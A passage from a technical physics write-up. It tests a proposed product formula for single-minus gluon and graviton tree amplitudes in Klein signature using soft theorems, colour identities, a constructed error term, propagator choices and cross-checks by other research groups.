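Gluon 3 is a bad choice in this example. Its soft factor is zero, but the five-gluon amplitude remains −1 however small ω_3 becomes. This happens because, without gluon 3, the outgoing arrows happen to add up to (3, 3), which is parallel to arrow 2, so the first corner of the remaining path lies on the chord. The limit therefore ends on a wall, where sg_{12} and sg_{1,23} need not approach a common value, and the argument for a middle gluon fails. Changing the slope of arrow 2 from 1 to 2 removes this coincidence, and the amplitude is then zero for every ω_3 below 1/4, as the theorem requires.

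### Two remarks in the preprint

Guevara and colleagues make two remarks about this check that seem to conflict. In the introduction, they list the soft theorem among several properties and say none of them "are evident from direct inspection". After the product formula, they write that the soft theorem is "direct to check" for the last gluon. The conflict looks worse because the introduction mentions the product formula just before the first remark.

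A later section of the preprint helps to resolve it. That section calls it "far from evident" that the solution of the recursion, which covers the whole half-collinear regime, has these properties. The second remark concerns only the product formula in R1, which contains the soft factor for gluon n as one of its factors. Even in R1, cyclic symmetry is still far from evident, since the formula singles out gluon 1.

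The general five-gluon expression shows how much harder the same limit is without the product form. As ω_5 goes to zero, momentum conservation turns sg_{2,34} into sg_{12}, sg_{12,3} into sg_{34}, and both sg_{23,4} and sg_{1,23} into sg_{41}. The eight terms then become

½ (sg_{45} + sg_{51}) A_{1234} + ¼ [ sg_{12,34} (sg_{51} sg_{45} + sg_{12} sg_{34}) − sg_{41} (sg_{51} sg_{12} + sg_{45} sg_{34}) ].

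The soft theorem requires only the first part, so the square bracket must vanish. One term in the bracket, sg_{12,34} sg_{12} sg_{34}, comes from the diagram in which gluons 1 and 2 meet, gluons 3 and 4 meet, and gluon 5 attaches to the internal line between the two pairs. In ordinary kinematics this diagram would be negligible in the soft limit, but here it contributes as much as the others.

To see that the terms cancel, write λ̃_5 as a combination of λ̃_4 and λ̃_1. For small ω_5, this gives

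[41] [12,34] = [51] [34] + [45] [12].

If the two products on the right have opposite signs, then sg_{51} sg_{45} = −sg_{12} sg_{34} and sg_{51} sg_{12} = −sg_{45} sg_{34}, so both sums in the square bracket are zero. If they have the same sign, then sg_{12,34} = sg_{41} sg_{51} sg_{34}, and each half of the square bracket equals 2 sg_{41} sg_{51} sg_{12}, so their difference is zero.

Eq. (28) therefore holds for five gluons throughout the half-collinear regime, away from the walls, even though internal lines contribute. The calculation uses all eight terms and an identity that isn't visible in any single term. In R1, the product formula doesn't contain sg_{12,34}, so nothing has to cancel in the soft limit of gluon 5.

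## Finding errors that the soft limit misses

The soft theorem can reveal that a formula is wrong even when it matches all the known amplitudes. The earlier rival rule, which first differs from the product formula at seven gluons, fails when gluon 7 becomes soft. For outgoing slopes 10, 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4, the soft factor and the amplitude without gluon 7 are both 1, so the seven-gluon amplitude should approach 1, but the rival rule gives zero however small ω_7 becomes.

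The stripped amplitude is constant within a chamber, so the soft theorem constrains it throughout every chamber that borders a soft limit. In a chamber that borders no soft limit, a formula can be wrong and still pass the soft-limit test for every gluon.

### A five-gluon error that passes every soft test

Take the arrows

λ̃_2 = (1, −3), λ̃_3 = (1, 3), λ̃_4 = (1, −1), λ̃_5 = (1, 2), λ̃_1 = (−4, −1).

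Arrows 2 to 5 point to the right, so these momenta lie in R1. The path has corners at (1, −3), (2, 0) and (3, −1), all below the chord, which has slope 1/4. At the middle corner the path bends down, away from the chord, so the product formula gives zero. In the grouped form used earlier, the eight terms of the long expression are +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1, −1 and +1, which also add up to zero.

Five of the brackets for these arrows are

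[2,34] = −8, [23,4] = 2, [3,45] = 5, [34,5] = −2, [23,45] = −2.

Now define an error term E that equals 1 wherever these five brackets have the signs −, +, +, −, − and equals 0 everywhere else. As a formula,

E = Θ(−[2,34]) Θ([23,4]) Θ([3,45]) Θ(−[34,5]) Θ(−[23,45]).

Adding E to the five-gluon product formula makes it wrong, because the sum is 1 for the arrows above and the correct amplitude is 0. E also doesn't look out of place. By momentum conservation, [3,45], [34,5] and [23,45] equal [12,3], [12,34] and [1,23], so E contains only signs that already occur in the long expression.

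No soft limit reveals the error. When a gluon becomes soft, two brackets that differ only in the position of that gluon approach the same value. For each of gluons 2 to 5, E requires two such brackets to have opposite signs, so one of them has to change sign before the limit, and E is zero from there on. If one ω shrinks from 1 while the other outgoing arrows stay fixed, this happens at the following values:

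| Soft gluon | Brackets that become equal | Signs required by E | E becomes zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [23,45] and [3,45] | − and + | ω_2 = 5/7 |
| 3 | [2,34] and [23,4] | − and + | ω_3 = 1/2 |
| 4 | [3,45] and [34,5] | + and − | ω_4 = 1/3 |
| 5 | [23,45] and [23,4] | − and + | ω_5 = 1/2 |

Gluon 1 can't become soft in R1, so there is no fifth limit to try.

With four gluons, no error can hide in this way. Write z̃_23 for the slope of λ̃_2 + λ̃_3, and so on. A four-gluon chamber that borders none of the three soft limits would need

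z̃_4 < z̃_23 < z̃_2 < z̃_34 < z̃_4,

or the same chain with every inequality reversed, and both are impossible. The soft theorem and the three-gluon amplitude therefore fix the four-gluon amplitude everywhere in R1.

The signs of the ten brackets define the five-gluon chambers, and in all but two of these chambers at least one gluon can become soft without any bracket changing sign. One exception is where E is 1, which is a single chamber because its five conditions also fix the signs of the other five brackets. The other is its mirror image, in which every slope has the opposite sign. A formula built from these ten signs that has the right soft limits can therefore be wrong only in these two chambers. The correct amplitude is zero in both, which is a reason to include some zeros among numerical tests, even though nonzero amplitudes usually test more.

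*One-Loop n-Point Gauge Theory Amplitudes, Unitarity and Collinear Limits* describes a similar problem with collinear limits, in which two momenta become parallel. Bern, Dixon and colleagues guessed a family of one-loop amplitudes partly from these limits. They warned that some functions have no singularity in any such limit, so adding one to the guess would go unnoticed. Their simplest example has five gluons. Its numerator is an antisymmetric product of four of the momenta, which vanishes whenever any two of the five are parallel. They proved their guess with separate arguments about the loop integrals.

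### What happens at six gluons

Testing the six-gluon formula would expose an error that occurs only at five gluons. Suppose we add a sixth gluon with slope 0 and very small ω_6 to the arrows above. Its soft factor is 1, so the six-gluon amplitude should equal the five-gluon amplitude. The six-gluon product formula gives 0, because the path still bends away from the chord at its second corner. The five-gluon formula with E gives 1, so one of the two formulas is wrong.

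The five-gluon error goes undetected only if a six-gluon error reproduces it in the soft limits. Such an error can be constructed. In each chamber next to a limit that leaves five gluons with E = 1, it equals the soft factor of the gluon that disappears, and it is zero in all other chambers. This never assigns two values to one chamber, because the original four outgoing gluons still have the conflicting signs from the table, whichever neighbours the extra gluon has, so none of them can become soft without crossing a wall.

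For the soft limit to miss the error at six gluons, the seven-gluon amplitude would also need an error, with soft limits that match the one at six, and so on for every higher n. A copying mistake in a single amplitude is unlikely to produce these matching errors, but a mistake in a rule that generates all the amplitudes might, because it would affect every n at once.

### Cyclicity and reflection

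Guevara and colleagues list four properties besides the soft theorem. The simplest is cyclicity, A_{12…n} = A_{2…n1}. The product formula satisfies this mostly by definition, because we use cyclicity to extend the formula to regions where another gluon has the negative ω.

Cyclicity becomes a test where two such regions overlap. In the earlier four-gluon example with slopes 3, 0 and −1, the arrows for gluons 3, 4 and 1 also fit into a half-plane, so the formula can start from gluon 2 instead. It then gives ¼ (sg_{23} + sg_{34}) (sg_{41} + sg_{12}) = 1, as before. For the five arrows that expose E, the formula can start only from gluon 1, so there is no second value to compare.

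Reflection relates an order to its reverse:

A_{12…n} = (−1)^n A_{n…21}.

With gluon 1 moved back to the front, the reversed order is 1, n, …, 2. Placing the outgoing arrows in reverse order gives the original path rotated by 180°. Every corner above the chord is now below it, and every bend changes direction, so each of the n−2 factors in the product formula changes sign. The overall sign change is (−1)^(n−2) = (−1)^n, so the formula passes the reversal check for every n.

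The formula with E fails the reflection test. For the reversed slopes, 2, −1, 3 and −3, both E and the correct amplitude are zero, so reflection would require 1 = −0. But E is easy to modify so that the formula passes. Let Ê equal E, except in the mirror-image chamber, where Ê is −1. Reversing the order of the arrows reverses all ten signs and so exchanges the two chambers, which makes Ê consistent with reflection. Ê still vanishes in every soft limit.

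### Decoupling and the Kleiss–Kuijf relations

The remaining two properties relate amplitudes with different colour orders. As Bern and colleagues explain, the colour factor of each order is the trace of a product of matrices, one for each gluon. Physicists can add a fictitious gluon whose matrix is proportional to the identity. This matrix commutes with all the others, so the extra particle doesn't interact with gluons, and any full amplitude that contains it must vanish. The trace is also the same wherever this matrix appears in the product. Therefore, if one gluon is moved through every position while the others keep their order, the resulting amplitudes must add up to zero. This is called U(1) decoupling, after the symmetry group of the extra particle.

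For gluon 1, Eq. (26) of the preprint states the identity as

A_{12…n} + A_{13…n2} + A_{14…n23} + … = 0.

The drawing shows why the product formula satisfies it for every n. We shear the path so that the chord is horizontal, then repeat the path endlessly to the left and right. Each term in the sum starts from a different corner of this repeated path, and its chord is the horizontal line through that corner. The term is nonzero only if all the other corners where the path bends down lie above the line and all the other corners where it bends up lie below it.

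The only starting corners that can meet this condition are the lowest corner where the path bends down and the highest corner where it bends up. Both meet it if the lowest down-bend is higher than the highest up-bend, and otherwise neither does. When both do, starting at the up-bend leaves that term with one fewer corner below the line, so the two terms have opposite signs and cancel.

The Kleiss–Kuijf relations are a larger set. Together with decoupling, they reduce the (n−1)! different cyclic orders to (n−2)! independent ones, which for five gluons means from 24 to 6. Guevara and colleagues give one example, Eq. (27):

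A_{12345} + A_{12354} + A_{12435} + A_{14235} = 0.

This is decoupling again, now for gluon 4, which moves through every position in the order 1, 2, 3, 5. If one of the four terms lies in R1, they all do, because R1 depends on the arrows and not on their order.

The table evaluates the identity for the earlier five-gluon example, with slopes 1, −3, 4 and −2 for gluons 2 to 5, and for the arrows that expose the error:

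| Order | Slopes, earlier example | Amplitude | Slopes, error example | Amplitude | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 | 1, −3, 4, −2 | −1 | −3, 3, −1, 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 12354 | 1, −3, −2, 4 | 1 | −3, 3, 2, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12435 | 1, 4, −3, −2 | 0 | −3, −1, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 14235 | 4, 1, −3, −2 | 0 | −1, −3, 3, 2 | 0 | 0 |

The correct amplitudes add up to zero in both examples. With E included, the second sum is 1, so the identity reveals the error. Contributions from E cannot cancel for any choice of momenta, because E is never negative. The first example does not reveal the error, because E is zero in all four of its orders. A numerical test of the identity needs momenta that put at least one order in the faulty chamber.

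The repaired error Ê can be negative, so its contributions might cancel. For the arrows of the second example, they cancel in Eq. (26), where order 12345 contributes 1 and order 13452 contributes −1, but not in Eq. (27), because none of the other three orders falls in the mirror-image chamber. An error can therefore pass the soft test, reflection and one decoupling identity but fail another.

The same four orders can be used to calculate the amplitude instead of testing it. Each order except 12345 lies in a chamber that borders a soft limit, so the soft theorem fixes its amplitude at zero. Eq. (27) then requires A_{12345} to be zero too. A mirrored argument covers the other isolated chamber. So for five gluons, the soft theorem and decoupling determine the amplitude throughout R1, given that it depends only on the ten signs. There are probably more isolated chambers at larger n, and this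 calculation doesn't show whether the colour identities always determine the amplitude in them.

### Why the known uniqueness theorems don't apply

For ordinary amplitudes, theorems rule out errors like E. In *Scattering Amplitudes from Soft Theorems and Infrared Behavior*, Rodina (2018) asked how much of an amplitude the soft theorems determine. For gluons, Rodina started with a sum of terms with unknown coefficients. Each term has the denominators of a tree diagram with three-line vertices and n−2 powers of momentum in the numerator. Rodina then imposed the soft theorem for every gluon, at leading order and at the next order in the soft momentum. For five gluons, only the correct amplitude remained.

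The general argument counts powers of momentum. If two candidates satisfy the same soft theorems, their difference must be negligible in every soft limit. But each term in the difference has at least two denominators of the form (p_i + p_{i+1})², and each of these makes the term grow in two soft limits. To make up for this growth when there are more than six gluons, the numerator needs n+4 powers of momentum, six more than the amplitude has. This count doesn't cover a special class of terms, which Rodina excludes separately.

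E is what Rodina calls a "soft theorem avoiding" term, but counting powers of momentum can't exclude it. Doubling the length of every arrow changes no sign, so E contains no such powers.

Arkani-Hamed, Rodina and Trnka reached a similar result without assuming the soft theorem in *Locality and Unitarity from Singularities and Gauge Invariance* (2016). They required gauge invariance, which means the amplitude must vanish when a gluon's momentum replaces its polarisation vector. With the same denominators and the same n−2 powers of momentum, requiring this for only n−1 of the gluons fixes the whole amplitude. Their proof adds one gluon at a time and takes its soft limit. Gauge invariance forces the leading term to be Weinberg's soft factor times the smaller amplitude. They then show, order by order in the soft momentum, that nothing else can be added.

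That last step works because the candidates are rational functions (ratios of polynomials), and a rational function that is zero at every order around a soft limit is zero everywhere. This isn't true of step functions. E is exactly zero near every soft limit but equals 1 in its own chamber. The denominators in these theorems also don't help in the half-collinear regime, because all the products p_i·p_j vanish there and can't be used to distinguish chambers.

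Brandhuber and colleagues point out that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish as rational functions of complex momenta. The uniqueness theorems confirm only this and do not determine the coefficients of the delta functions.

Other reconstructions from soft limits also need assumptions. *Tree level amplitudes from soft theorems* (2022) rebuilds gluon amplitudes by assuming that the soft factors are universal and that the amplitudes have a double-copy structure, which relates gluon amplitudes to gravity. *Can Locality, Unitarity, and Hidden Zeros Completely Determine Tree-Level Amplitudes?* (2026) shows that the leading and next-to-leading theorems for two pions becoming soft together are enough to fix the tree amplitudes of the non-linear sigma model, a theory of pions.

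### How soft theorems build the graviton amplitude

In their graviton paper of March 2026, Guevara and colleagues use soft theorems to construct single-minus amplitudes instead of checking them. They need more than the leading theorem. Gravity has an infinite-dimensional symmetry called Lw_{1+∞}, which supplies a soft theorem for each power of the soft momentum. The authors assume that this tower, already known for amplitudes with two minus-helicity gravitons, also holds for one. Inside a chamber it adds up to

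M_{1…n} = ½ Σ_i |[si]| M^{(i)},

where s is a plus-helicity graviton and i runs over all the others. M^{(i)} is the stripped amplitude without s, with λ̃_i + λ̃_s in place of λ̃_i.

The construction starts from the three-graviton amplitude, M_{123} = |[12]|, and adds one graviton at a time. In this paper the minus-helicity graviton comes last, so four gravitons have outgoing arrows 1, 2 and 3. Let these have slopes 0, 1 and 5 and every ω = 1, which makes λ̃_4 = (−3, −6). Without graviton 1, the amplitude is [32] = 4. Adding graviton 1 gives three terms:

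- For i = 2, the shifted amplitude is [32] + [31] = 9. Multiplying by |[12]| = 1 gives 9.
- For i = 3, the shifted amplitude is [32] − [21] = 3. Multiplying by |[13]| = 5 gives 15.
- For i = 4, the amplitude stays at 4, because it is written without λ̃_4. Multiplying by |[14]| = 6 gives 24.

Half the sum is 24. The general four-graviton expression from the recursion,

½ ( |[12]| |[34]| + |[13]| |[24]| + |[14]| |[23]| ),

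gives the same three terms. So does the product that the authors derive for their region, which for four gravitons is ([21] + [31]) [32] = 6 · 4.

As in the gluon soft limit, the derivation holds only if ω_s is small enough to avoid crossing a wall. To reach larger ω_s, the authors assume that the amplitude is analytic throughout the chamber, meaning that a single smooth formula holds there. Their chamber contains places where two partial sums have the same slope, and a gluon amplitude can jump at such places. The soft theorems don't imply that the graviton amplitude stays smooth there. The authors show this with a separate Berends–Giele calculation, which also reproduces the product.

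For gluons, constancy within a chamber takes the place of analyticity, but it helps only if the chamber borders a soft limit. The graviton paper works in a region where five gluons do not have this problem. In that region, all but one of the outgoing slopes must lie on the same side of the minus-helicity particle's slope. In the chamber where E is 1, and in its mirror image, two outgoing slopes always lie on each side of gluon 1's slope (in the example, −3 and −1 lie below 1/4, and 2 and 3 above it). Guevara and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not know whether their construction works outside the decay region.

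## Assumptions both checks share, and recalculations by other groups

The recursion and the soft theorem both use real spinors, treat the amplitude as a product of delta functions, and handle a propagator at p² = 0 with Feynman's iε. If one of these assumptions were a poor choice, the product formula would still pass both checks.

### Real spinors and delta functions

The formula needs real spinors because a complex number has no sign. The gluon preprint's abstract nevertheless lists complex momenta among the cases where the amplitudes are nonzero. In a footnote, Guevara and colleagues are more cautious, writing only that they "believe" the amplitudes also exist for complex momenta and that the amplitudes' continuation would be interesting to understand.

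In the four-gluon calculation, sg_{12} arose because a real delta function divides [12] by its absolute value. Brandhuber and colleagues explain that the complex version divides [12] by itself, so the ratio is 1. They conclude that every sign becomes a fixed +1 or −1 and that the stripped amplitude has the same value throughout the half-collinear regime, which would leave no walls or chambers to check. The count of terms used earlier to catch copying errors shows, for example, that if all the signs became +1, the general expressions for three to six gluons would equal 1 everywhere. Brandhuber and colleagues leave the complex counterpart of the stripped amplitude at general n as an open question.

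The delta functions affect what a numerical test can find. For small but nonzero ε, the spike in 1/(x + iε) has height 1/ε and width of order ε. Its area stays at π as ε shrinks, but its value at any fixed nonzero x goes to zero. A program that adds up Feynman diagrams at generic momenta will therefore get zero in the limit, whether the product formula is right or wrong. To detect the amplitude, the program has to integrate over a range of momenta that includes the half-collinear ones.

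Brandhuber and colleagues argue that the spikes must be kept because they follow from the Feynman rules with the standard iε. They also point out that amplitudes confined to such a small set of momenta do not themselves contribute to cross sections, the quantities that colliders measure. So no measurement can show whether the standard iε is the right one here.

### Other choices of propagator

In ordinary spacetime, Feynman's iε comes from ordering events in time. Klein signature has two time directions, so it has no such order. Guevara and colleagues simply adopt Feynman's propagator, noting that others have been considered in this signature.

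In April 2026, Serrani and Skvortsov worked out what happens with a general propagator,

PV(1/p²) − iπ α(p) δ(p²),

where the delta function has the usual area of 1. Any function α is allowed, because changing it only adds a solution of the free equation of motion. Feynman's propagator has α = 1. The retarded and advanced propagators, which let influences travel only forwards or only backwards in time, have α equal to the sign of the energy or to minus that sign.

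Each internal line that is replaced by its spike then contributes its own factor of α. With gluon 1 as the minus-helicity gluon, and with the ½ that Serrani and Skvortsov leave out, the four-gluon amplitude becomes

A_{1234} = ½ [α(p_{34}) sg_{12} sg_{34} + α(p_{23}) sg_{23} sg_{41}].

Setting α = −1 replaces iε with −iε. This takes the complex conjugate of all n−3 propagators in each diagram, which multiplies the stripped amplitude by (−1)^(n−3). The product formula then changes sign for even n. The soft factor also changes sign, because its spikes come from the same propagator, so the altered formula still passes the soft test. The two checks would detect a calculation that mixed the two prescriptions, but they cannot determine which one to use.

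With α = 0, only the principal values remain and the four-gluon amplitude is zero everywhere, so for four gluons the claim in the preprint's title depends on the propagator. The five-gluon amplitude is not zero everywhere, because the coinciding poles still contribute. For the earlier example with slopes 1, −3, 4 and −2, its value is ¼ instead of −1. Only the three-gluon amplitude, which has no internal line, is the same for every α.

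In R1, the product formula also holds at every n for a version of the retarded propagator in which α is the sign of the total ω of the gluons on the opposite side of the internal line from gluon 1. It holds because those gluons are all outgoing in R1, so their total ω is positive and α is 1 on every line of every diagram.

Outside R1 the two propagators disagree. For the earlier arrows λ̃_1 = (1, 0), λ̃_2 = (1, −2), λ̃_3 = (1, 1) and λ̃_4 = (−3, 1), Feynman's propagator gives −1. With the other propagator, the two diagrams have opposite signs because gluons 2 and 3 have total ω = 2 while gluons 3 and 4 have total ω = −2, so the amplitude is zero. If gluon 4 has minus helicity instead of gluon 1, the totals are ω_1 + ω_2 = 2 and ω_2 + ω_3 = 2, and the amplitude is −1 again. The stripped amplitude then depends on which gluon has minus helicity, so it no longer has cyclic symmetry. This is a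 good reason to require α(p) = α(−p), which rules out the other propagator but not α = −1 or α = 0.

U(1) decoupling doesn't constrain α for four gluons. Each internal line occurs in two of the three colour orders, with opposite signs, so the sum is zero for any α.

Lorentz invariance is more restrictive. Serrani and Skvortsov note that in ordinary spacetime it allows α to be only a constant plus a multiple of the sign of the energy, unless something such as a heat bath singles out a direction. In Klein signature the sign of a frequency has no invariant meaning, so α must be a constant, c. For four gluons, c only rescales the amplitude. From five gluons on, it also changes how the amplitude varies from chamber to chamber, because the terms with two spikes scale with c² while the contribution from coinciding poles doesn't depend on c. In the five-gluon example, the result is ¼ − (5/4)c². The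 values c = 1 and c = −1, which correspond to 1/(p² + iε) and 1/(p² − iε), both give −1.

This dependence is unusual for a tree amplitude. At generic momenta no internal line has p² = 0, so the Parke–Taylor formula is the same for every α. Single-minus tree amplitudes vanish at generic momenta. It would be more accurate to call Eq. (39) the amplitude for Feynman's propagator than simply "the amplitude", although reversing the prescription changes only the overall sign.

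### How far other groups have recalculated

Serrani and Skvortsov also recalculated the three- and four-gluon amplitudes from an action for self-dual Yang–Mills theory with one field for each helicity, then repeated the calculation in light-cone gauge. Their four-gluon result has the same two terms as the preprint's, with the same relative sign. They drop factors of ½ and iπ to keep the expressions short, so the comparison doesn't test the overall size.

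For five gluons, they calculated one of the five diagrams, the one in which gluons 2 and 3 meet and gluons 4 and 5 meet, with both internal lines replaced by spikes. This gives sg_{23} sg_{45} sg_{1,23}, one of the eight terms in the preprint's expression. They didn't calculate the contributions from coinciding poles, which are harder. For general n, they relied on the preprint.

*Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS4* (Heuveline, Ruzziconi and colleagues, August 2026) uses a very different method. It studies gluons in anti-de Sitter space, a negatively curved space with a boundary, and calculates correlators, which describe how the gluon field at several points of the boundary is related. Each boundary gluon has a three-dimensional momentum, and the length of that momentum serves as the gluon's energy. When the total energy E goes to zero, all four components of momentum are conserved, and the correlator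 has a pole 1/E whose coefficient is the flat-space amplitude.

For one minus-helicity and three plus-helicity gluons, the coefficient is a sum of two terms that cancel at generic momenta, but their denominators vanish in the half-collinear regime. Heuveline and colleagues insert the standard iε there and obtain an expression proportional to ½ (sg_{12} sg_{34} + sg_{23} sg_{41}). This confirms the relative sign of the two diagrams by a separate method, but not the iε, which they assumed. Following the continuation from anti-de Sitter space to Klein signature might show which prescription emerges, because regularity in the interior already picks out a unique propagator in the Euclidean version of the self-dual theory. The comparison with flat space stops at four gluons, and it doesn't come from an outside group, since Strominger is an author of both papers.

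Brandhuber and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London had already published a longer paper in March. They did most of its calculations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and confirmed them all themselves. They assume the preprint's stripped amplitude rather than rederiving it, and use it to build the corresponding amplitude in N=4 super Yang–Mills theory, a highly symmetric relative of the theory of gluons. They compare the three-particle result with a formula known since 2008.

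They then prove for every n that the amplitude respects dual conformal symmetry, which acts on the corners of the closed polygon formed by the particles' momenta. Its essential operation is inversion, which sends each corner x to x/x². Each sign in the stripped amplitude is the sign of a bracket of two neighbouring blocks of gluons, which involves three corners of the polygon. A suitable choice of origin makes every x² positive. Inversion then multiplies the bracket by a positive factor, so its sign doesn't change.

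Since the proof works for each sign separately, any function of such signs has the symmetry, even if it is the wrong formula for the amplitude. The error term E from the previous section is an example, because its five brackets all compare neighbouring blocks. The result shows that the amplitudes fit into a larger symmetric structure, but it is not evidence for the particular values in the product formula. The same paper also evaluates an integral over a Grassmannian, a geometric space that encodes many amplitudes of this theory. The integral reproduces every factor of the single-minus amplitude except the stripped amplitude.

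Miller's August 2026 review of self-dual theories contains no new calculation of these amplitudes. Miller still writes in the main text and summary table that single-minus tree amplitudes vanish except in the three-particle case. A footnote adds the recent finding that they are distributions in a spacetime with two time directions. The two statements are compatible because the old result holds at generic momenta.

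None of these recalculations goes beyond five gluons. For six or more gluons, the support for the formula comes from work by the preprint's authors and the OpenAI models.

### The same proof for gravitons

In March 2026, Guevara and colleagues repeated the recursion proof for gravitons, again using GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model. The graviton proof follows the same three steps as the gluon proof.

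Gravitons have no colour order, so the recursion divides the outgoing particles into groups of any kind, not just consecutive blocks. V and V̄ become sums over spanning trees. These are not Feynman diagrams but graphs that have one point for each outgoing graviton and connect all the points without closed loops. For V̄, each edge between gravitons u and v contributes

|[uv]| Θ([A, B] / [uv]),

where A and B are the two groups left when the edge is removed, with u in A and v in B. V has a minus sign inside Θ. The gluon functions have the same form, except that they use only one tree, the chain 2–3–…–n, and have sg_{uv} in place of |[uv]|.

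To show that V vanishes, Guevara and colleagues use a version of the weighted-variance identity for trees. It can be written in the notation of the gluon proof, with x for a particle's deviation from the mean slope and P_A for the sum of ω_a x_a over group A:

Σ P_A (x_u − x_v) = Σ ω_a x_a².

The left side is a sum over edges, and the right side is a sum over particles. Since P_B = −P_A, each edge contributes P_A x_u + P_B x_v. Each edge at a therefore multiplies x_a by the P of the group containing a, which equals minus the P of the group across that edge. The groups across all the edges at a together contain every particle except a, so their P's add up to −ω_a x_a, and the total coefficient of x_a is ω_a x_a. For a chain, this is the summation by parts used for gluons. As before, the right side is positive, so at least one edge has a positive ratio [A, B]/[uv], and every term in V contains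 a zero.

To turn V̄ into a product in the last step, Guevara and colleagues use the directed matrix-tree theorem, which writes a sum over trees as a determinant. In their decay region there is also an elementary argument. There, only one outgoing graviton has a larger slope than the minus-helicity graviton. Any group without this outlier has a negative P, so the step functions keep exactly those trees in which the slopes increase towards the outlier. Each of the other outgoing gravitons can then be joined independently to any one with a larger slope, and the sum over trees becomes a product. With slopes 0, 1, 2 and 9 and every ω = 1, it is

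(1 + 2 + 9) · (1 + 8) · 7 = 756.

The graviton proof gives the gluon proof only limited support. It shows that the method works in another theory, but both papers have the same authors and use the same iε prescription and construction of V and V̄, so a mistake in that construction could affect both.

### Testing the gluon formula with gravitons

Serrani and Skvortsov found a relation for comparing the two formulas. Each vertex in self-dual gravity is the square of the gluon vertex. One factor, together with the propagators, gives the gluon diagram. The other satisfies the same algebraic identity as the colour factors, so the diagrams can be sorted by particle ordering, as they are for gluons. A graviton amplitude is then a sum of gluon amplitudes with different orderings, each multiplied by a product of brackets. Serrani and Skvortsov use the relation to recover the four-graviton amplitude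 from two gluon amplitudes.

For five particles, with particle 1 the minus-helicity one, the relation reads

M_{12345} = Σ [2a] [2a,b] [c1] A_{12abc},

where a, b, c runs over the six orders of 3, 4 and 5. A good place to try it is the chamber where no soft limit can reveal an error in the gluon formula. The earlier arrows from that chamber have slopes −3, 3, −1 and 2 for particles 2 to 5, every outgoing ω = 1, and λ̃_1 = (−4, −1):

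| Order | Product of brackets | Gluon amplitude | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12345 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 12354 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 12435 | −140 | 0 | 0 |
| 12453 | −176 | −1 | 176 |
| 12534 | 175 | 1 | 175 |
| 12543 | 55 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 351.

On the graviton side, four outgoing particles have 16 spanning trees. Two of the outgoing slopes are above particle 1's and two are below, so the product formula for gravitons doesn't apply and the trees must be checked one by one. Eight of them pass all their step functions. Their values are 24, 15, 6, 20, 36, 90, 40 and 120, which also add up to 351.

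The error term E would fail this test. It equals 1 in the orders 12345 and 12543, so it would raise the gluon side by 84 + 55 = 139, to 490. The repaired error Ê, which passes the soft-limit and reflection checks, also gives 490 because none of the six orders lies in the mirror-image chamber.

For seven particles, the comparison involves 120 colour orders and 1,296 spanning trees, which takes little computation. It would test the gluon formula beyond the six-gluon case that the physicists worked out by hand, but it would not test the choice of iε, because both sides of the comparison use the same one.

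### What remains unpublished

In April 2026, Serrani and Skvortsov cited the gluon paper by its preprint number, without a journal. In that preprint, Guevara and colleagues promised details on gluons and announced several extensions. Their graviton paper provides one of these extensions, with an explicit sum over trees for gravitons anywhere in the half-collinear regime. Brandhuber and colleagues provided the supersymmetric extension.

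A proof assistant could check much of the gluon proof without great difficulty. Given the recursion, the argument in R1 needs only finite sums, signs and the variance identity. The master identity would take more work because it involves products of distributions and a Fourier transform. Even a complete formal proof would have to take Feynman's propagator as part of the definition of the amplitude.
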